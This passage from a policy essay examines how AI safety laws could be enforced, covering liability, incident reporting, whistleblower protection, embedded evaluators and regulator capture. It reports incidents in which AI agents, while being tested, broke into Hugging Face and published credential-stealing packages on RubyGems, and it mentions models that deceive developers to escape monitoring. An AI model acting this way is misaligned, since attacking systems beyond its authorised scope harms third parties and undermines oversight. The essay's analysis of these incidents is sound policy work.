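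The legal model is the British offence of failure to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025. A large organisation is guilty if an employee or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless it shows that it had reasonable prevention procedures. An organisation is large if it meets two of three conditions: more than 250 staff, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million. Slabe's two elements include no size test, so a small developer could face prosecution if its system did enough harm. Legislators could copy the British exemption for smaller organisations, but it would also exempt a small group that released a very dangerous AI model.

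An older British offence, failure to prevent bribery, shows how such a law can work. In 2017 the engine-maker Rolls-Royce obtained a deferred prosecution agreement over bribery and paid £497 million. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company that had employed about 30 people and had reported itself. The jury rejected its defence that its procedures were adequate, but the judge imposed no punishment because the company was dormant and had no money. The large company avoided conviction and the small one did not, much as the strong version of the prediction would suggest. But in 2022 a British subsidiary of Glencore pleaded guilty to both this offence and bribery itself, and had to pay about £280 million.

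Most cases would depend on what counts as "reasonable". If every lab used equally weak safeguards, each could argue that it had followed normal practice. Krook notes that English courts accept a profession's usual practice as a defence to negligence only if the practice withstands logical scrutiny, and a court could apply the same test here. Krook would also convict developers without proof of fault when their agents create risks to society. Slabe opposes this for serious crimes, because convicting a lab that had done everything right would weaken the meaning of a conviction and discourage useful work.

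### Objections

Personal liability can produce scapegoats. A lab might make a safety director responsible for every release without the power to stop one, then blame that person after an accident. In the Uber case, the person in the driver's seat was convicted, and regulators fined TSB's technology chief but not its chief executive. Naming managers in advance helps only if the regulator checks that each has the budget and authority to prevent a breach.

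Heavy penalties also give people more reason to hide problems. A manager who fears prison may avoid running a test whose result would prove that the lab knew of a danger. Slabe's defence reduces this incentive, since a lab without test records would struggle to prove that it had been careful, but it might also lead labs to collect reassuring paperwork. Smaller penalties for promptly reported breaches would give labs more reason to come forward, provided that they stood a real chance of being caught if they kept quiet.

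A lab could move risky work to a country with weaker rules, but it would find it harder to give up its customers, so a law that applies to every model sold in a market would still give regulators some leverage. Krook adds that several British corporate offences, including failure to prevent fraud and bribery, already cover conduct abroad. Such offences would be less effective against a company that trains an unreleased model overseas and has no British business.

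Finally, penalties can delay research that people need. Companies that fear liability for things they could not reasonably prevent tend to overspend on precautions, as Diamantis acknowledges in discussing the employee rule. The hacking tests that went wrong in 2026 were meant to measure what the models could do, so a lab ordered to pause them might release a model without knowing how dangerous it was. A court that ordered a pause could make an exception for tests on sealed systems under outside supervision, and bar the lab from releasing any new model it had not been able to test.

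## Who would find violations and stop enforcers from backing down?

Better detection can substitute for a larger fine. Tarn, the invented lab that gained $600 million by skipping a safety test, could expect to profit even from a $1.5 billion fine if its chance of punishment were 25 per cent. At 40 per cent, the expected fine would equal the gain. Punishment requires someone to discover the breach and officials to see the case through. If outsiders discover half of all such breaches and officials pursue half of those, the chance of punishment is 25 per cent. Raising either rate to 80 per cent would bring it to 40 per cent.

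### Incident reports

A lab is usually the first to know that something has gone wrong, so frontier AI laws require labs to report critical safety incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that arguably none of the California, New York and Illinois laws covered the break-in.

The three laws share a definition of a reportable incident, which covers four kinds. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if nobody designed the test to provoke the deception and the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, but not of a real company, so the break-in may meet the condition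 about the test. It is less clear that the agents deceived OpenAI, since they may only have used every route they could find. Arnold and Llerena think the condition about catastrophe is the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did little financial damage. They also object that a lab often cannot judge how much an incident raises the risk until someone has investigated it, which is the purpose of reporting it.

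*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, finds a similar gap in Europe. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but courts don't have to follow them. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but not an incident in May 2026 when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

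Even a legally required report may contain very little. In California, a lab need only give the date of the incident, a brief description, the reason it counts as reportable and whether it arose from the lab's internal use of the model. SB 53 does not let the state's emergency agency, which receives the reports, order a technical investigation. Schwab and colleagues cite research showing that neither California nor the EU has a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report.

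California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a broader definition of the incidents labs must report. LawAI suggests requiring labs to report a list of observable events, such as a model circumventing its controls or attacking a computer system, even if they cause no harm. The state could also compel records and testimony. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

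But a lab can report only what it has noticed. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not realise its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three break-ins, and later a fourth. If labs had to report incidents but not look for them, the rule would favour the lab that searched least, so LawAI would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

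### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a lab has missed or hidden. In May 2024 OpenAI faced a backlash for pressing departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising it. Lawfare credits the backlash with building support for legal protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 now forbids labs from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

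Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed which employees SB 53 protects. The law covers those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the servers and discovers an escaped agent would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report law-breaking. But much dangerous conduct at a lab may be legal, and LawAI had urged the state to protect warnings about public safety even when nobody has broken a rule. Most frontier AI frameworks include some protection for whistleblowers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but New York's RAISE Act does not. FPF's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists this among the main differences between the two state laws.

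SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when the penalties in a case exceed $1 million. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of what it recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The gap is large, though health care may differ in other ways.

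The SEC pays whistleblowers only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so copying its rule into SB 53 would produce no award for a single violation, where the maximum fine is exactly $1 million. Under the same rule, a whistleblower would receive at least $150 million from a $1.5 billion European fine. That would compensate even a highly paid researcher for a lost career, though it might also tempt someone to let a breach grow before reporting it.

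The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff, but it offers no reward. A researcher employed in San Francisco would struggle to enforce these protections against an American employer. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can file a formal complaint about its developer, though a start-up may hesitate to complain about a supplier it cannot easily replace. A panel of independent scientists, which does not have that worry, can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

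### Assessors inside the labs

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, employee-like access to its offices and systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. METR's staff see roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees. According to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic does not pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their employees and relies on funding from individuals, charities and government bodies.

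Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can make it remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, privileged legal communications and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had said that no important information was missing except where the report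 noted it. Closer access may therefore produce better-informed conclusions that outsiders find harder to check.

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models. In November 2026 it announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI behaviour; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

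Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded assessors to the government examiners who work inside large banks.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Resident examiners at a large US bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The regulator |
| Who pays? | METR's donors | METR's donors, for METR's part | Banks, through compulsory fees |
| What do they see? | Roughly what the company's risk team sees | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Any record they ask for |
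| Who controls publication? | METR, after redactions | The assessors, after redactions and possible delays | The regulator, which normally keeps findings secret |
| Can they force a change? | No | No | Yes, through the regulator's orders and fines |
| Who can end the arrangement? | Anthropic | OpenAI, since no law requires it | Not the bank |

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too easy to dismiss. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. According to Mission Local, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual third-party audits, which SB 53 left out.

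An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why it matters who chooses and pays an inspector. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants, each of which had to commission a pollution audit. Some kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit, and the plants assigned to them went on to pollute less. METR has one of these safeguards because of how it is funded, but the labs still choose their assessors and nobody routinely repeats the assessors' work.

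### Do bank examiners get captured?

Bank examiners have sometimes been unwilling to confront a bank despite their legal powers. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. The staff he interviewed described a culture in which people deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. In 2017 the national bank regulator admitted that its examiners had learned in January 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints over Wells Fargo's sales incentives but had not pressed for an explanation. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors.

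These failures are famous, but banks that examiners kept out of trouble do not make the news. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) found a better test in a natural experiment. In 1983 the office that supervised savings institutions in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff left. The institutions it supervised then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that bank regulators were more likely to leave for private employers when enforcement was strict. If banks mainly hired regulators to reward leniency, we would expect more of them to leave when enforcement was lax.

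Examiners thus seem to reduce risk even though some become too deferential. Embedded assessors face the same social pressure without a regulator behind them, and Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that such assessors can warn a lab but cannot stop it. Their one advantage is that they can publish, whereas the supervisors' warnings about Silicon Valley Bank were secret until it failed.

### Court review and written reasons

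Even if an assessor's warning leads to a case, prosecutors might offer the lab a lenient deal. Werle proposes a law requiring them to file every deferred prosecution agreement with a court, along with the charges, the supporting facts and a written explanation of why the deal serves the public. The judge could reject a deal if the facts did not support the charges or the terms did not serve the public interest. Because a company commits a crime through its employees, prosecutors would have to identify at least one person who had done wrong. The law would ban non-prosecution agreements with companies, since no judge reviews them. Companies would also gain protections, including the right to contest weak evidence and a judge's supervision if prosecutors alleged a breach.

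Werle's law would have blocked Boeing's 2025 agreement. But it would not let judges order prosecutors to bring charges, so officials determined to protect a company could still drop the case outright.

Britain already has court review. A judge holds two hearings, decides whether the terms are "fair, reasonable and proportionate", and publishes the reasons. When Rolls-Royce sought its agreement in 2017, the judge wrote that his first reaction was to wonder when any company would face prosecution if this one did not, and then explained why he approved the deal. British judges approved all of the first dozen agreements, so review has so far done more to explain leniency than to prevent it. It also hasn't reliably produced the cases against individuals that Werle hopes for. Prosecutors charged individuals over the conduct behind the agreements with Tesco, Serco, G4S, Güralp and Sarclad, but won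 no convictions.

American judges review civil antitrust settlements under the Tunney Act, which Congress passed in 1974 because it feared that powerful companies were lobbying for soft deals. Their power to reject a settlement is limited, and when a judge refused to approve one with Microsoft in 1995, an appeals court overruled him. But the review can expose how officials reached a deal. In 2025 the Justice Department settled its challenge to Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of a rival, Juniper Networks, and then dismissed two senior antitrust officials, one of whom publicly blamed lobbyists for the settlement. That November a judge allowed a group of state attorneys general to join the review.

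Courts have been less willing to make monitors' reports public. In 2016, a judge ordered the publication of a report on HSBC's progress, but an appeals court reversed the order the following year. A civil settlement over diesel emissions did require Volkswagen to publish yearly reports by an outside auditor, so publication is at least workable. A monitor at a frontier lab could leave exploitable details out of a public report and still list the recommendations the lab had refused.

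Stated reasons are also useful when officials drop a case. In 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office abandoned an investigation into the arms company BAE Systems' sales to Saudi Arabia. It openly cited national security, after Saudi Arabia had threatened to stop sharing intelligence on terrorism. Campaigners challenged the decision and won in the High Court, but the country's highest court ruled against them in 2008. The US Justice Department continued its own investigation, and in 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in Washington and paid $400 million.

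### Several enforcers, and who funds them

BAE did not escape punishment, because its own government could not close the American case. Something similar happened within the United States in 2012, when New York's new Department of Financial Services threatened to revoke Standard Chartered's licence over sanctions evasion while federal agencies were still investigating. The bank agreed to pay the state $340 million within days and settled with the federal agencies four months later. New York has put its new frontier AI office in the same department.

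*Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, 2014) provides broader evidence by comparing how federal and state supervisors, who take turns examining many American banks, rated the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors. More banks failed where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones. It also found signs that concern for the local economy explained part of the difference between supervisors. By that reasoning, California, where most American frontier labs are based, should be the most lenient enforcer, but it has sued OpenAI and no federal agency has.

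Enforcers also need money. A levy of 0.1 per cent on the revenue of five labs that each earned $50 billion a year would raise $250 million annually, enough to employ 500 specialists at $500,000 each, including overheads. The EU's evaluation unit has many times fewer staff. Small developers would pay little or nothing.

But the regulator must not have to compete for the companies that fund it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders could choose their regulator by changing their type of licence. One regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, received 12 to 15 per cent of its revenue from Washington Mutual, and the office's leaders resisted tougher action against the bank. Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the office. A frontier regulator would depend even more on each lab, so the law would have to fix the levy and give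 the labs no choice of regulator.

Independent funding does not help if an agency's leaders do not want to enforce the law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than from Congress's annual budget, but the Trump administration still dropped many of its cases.

### Private regulators and contracts

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, wants governments to get some of the expertise they lack from private companies. In this "regulatory market", the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them, and each developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods. They might also compete to be lenient, as the Office of Thrift Supervision did, unless the government checked their results and withdrew licences from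 those that failed. Ball's plan carries the same risk, but developers could decline to join it.

Hadfield would also make developers register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose how they trained and tested them. Businesses would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, so the government could halt a dangerous one by suspending its registration. That sanction would be powerful, but officials might hesitate to suspend a model that thousands of businesses relied on. The proposed threshold started just above the largest model of 2023, so it left out small developers, and Hadfield intends the disclosures to be a light burden on developers of any size. Compulsory private oversight could cost small developers much more, unless the law exempted them or competition made it cheap.

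Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a lab first publish, on its own initiative, who can stop a model, who outside the lab checks the decision, and how long checking takes compared with building. Next, the lab would sign a contract giving an outside supervisor the power to stop it, and legislation would later make the arrangement permanent. They note that banking supervision also began by agreement. The contract would correct the main weakness of today's embedded assessors only if the lab could not cancel it during a dispute. The same questions would go to developers of every size and to the hospitals and factories that use AI. A ten-person start-up could easily name the person who can stop its model, but would find it much harder to pay an outsider to stand ready to do so.

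### Objections

Several enforcers may demand the same information in different forms. OpenAI, for example, faces eleven government suits as well as European inquiries. Frontier labs can afford to comply with each demand, but a small developer answering to two regulators might not be able to. Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden by letting labs file a brief notice during an emergency and a full report afterwards, with periodic reports for less urgent matters. OpenAI has called for common international reporting standards, according to LawAI.

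More enforcers also mean more opportunities for political abuse. A state that is independent enough to pursue a lab the president favours can also use that independence to harass a lab. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked President Trump poorly on antisemitism. A court can reject an abusive demand, but the company still has to pay its lawyers.

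Regulators can leak, too. In April 2025 the national bank regulator disclosed that hackers had been reading its staff's emails for more than a year, including sensitive information about banks' finances. Some large banks then cut back the data they sent it electronically. A file describing how to defeat a frontier model's safeguards would be more dangerous to lose. Inspectors could read the most sensitive material on the lab's premises instead of copying it, as METR's staff can, though the lab would then control the evidence.

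Enforcers' dependence on the labs for expertise is the hardest problem to avoid. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes how SB 53 relies on the labs to design their own safety practices and on the state to verify their claims, and it calls for stronger outside evaluation. By the time the paper appeared in November 2026, one contributor had moved to Anthropic and an adviser to OpenAI. Another had joined the California agency that receives the labs' incident reports.
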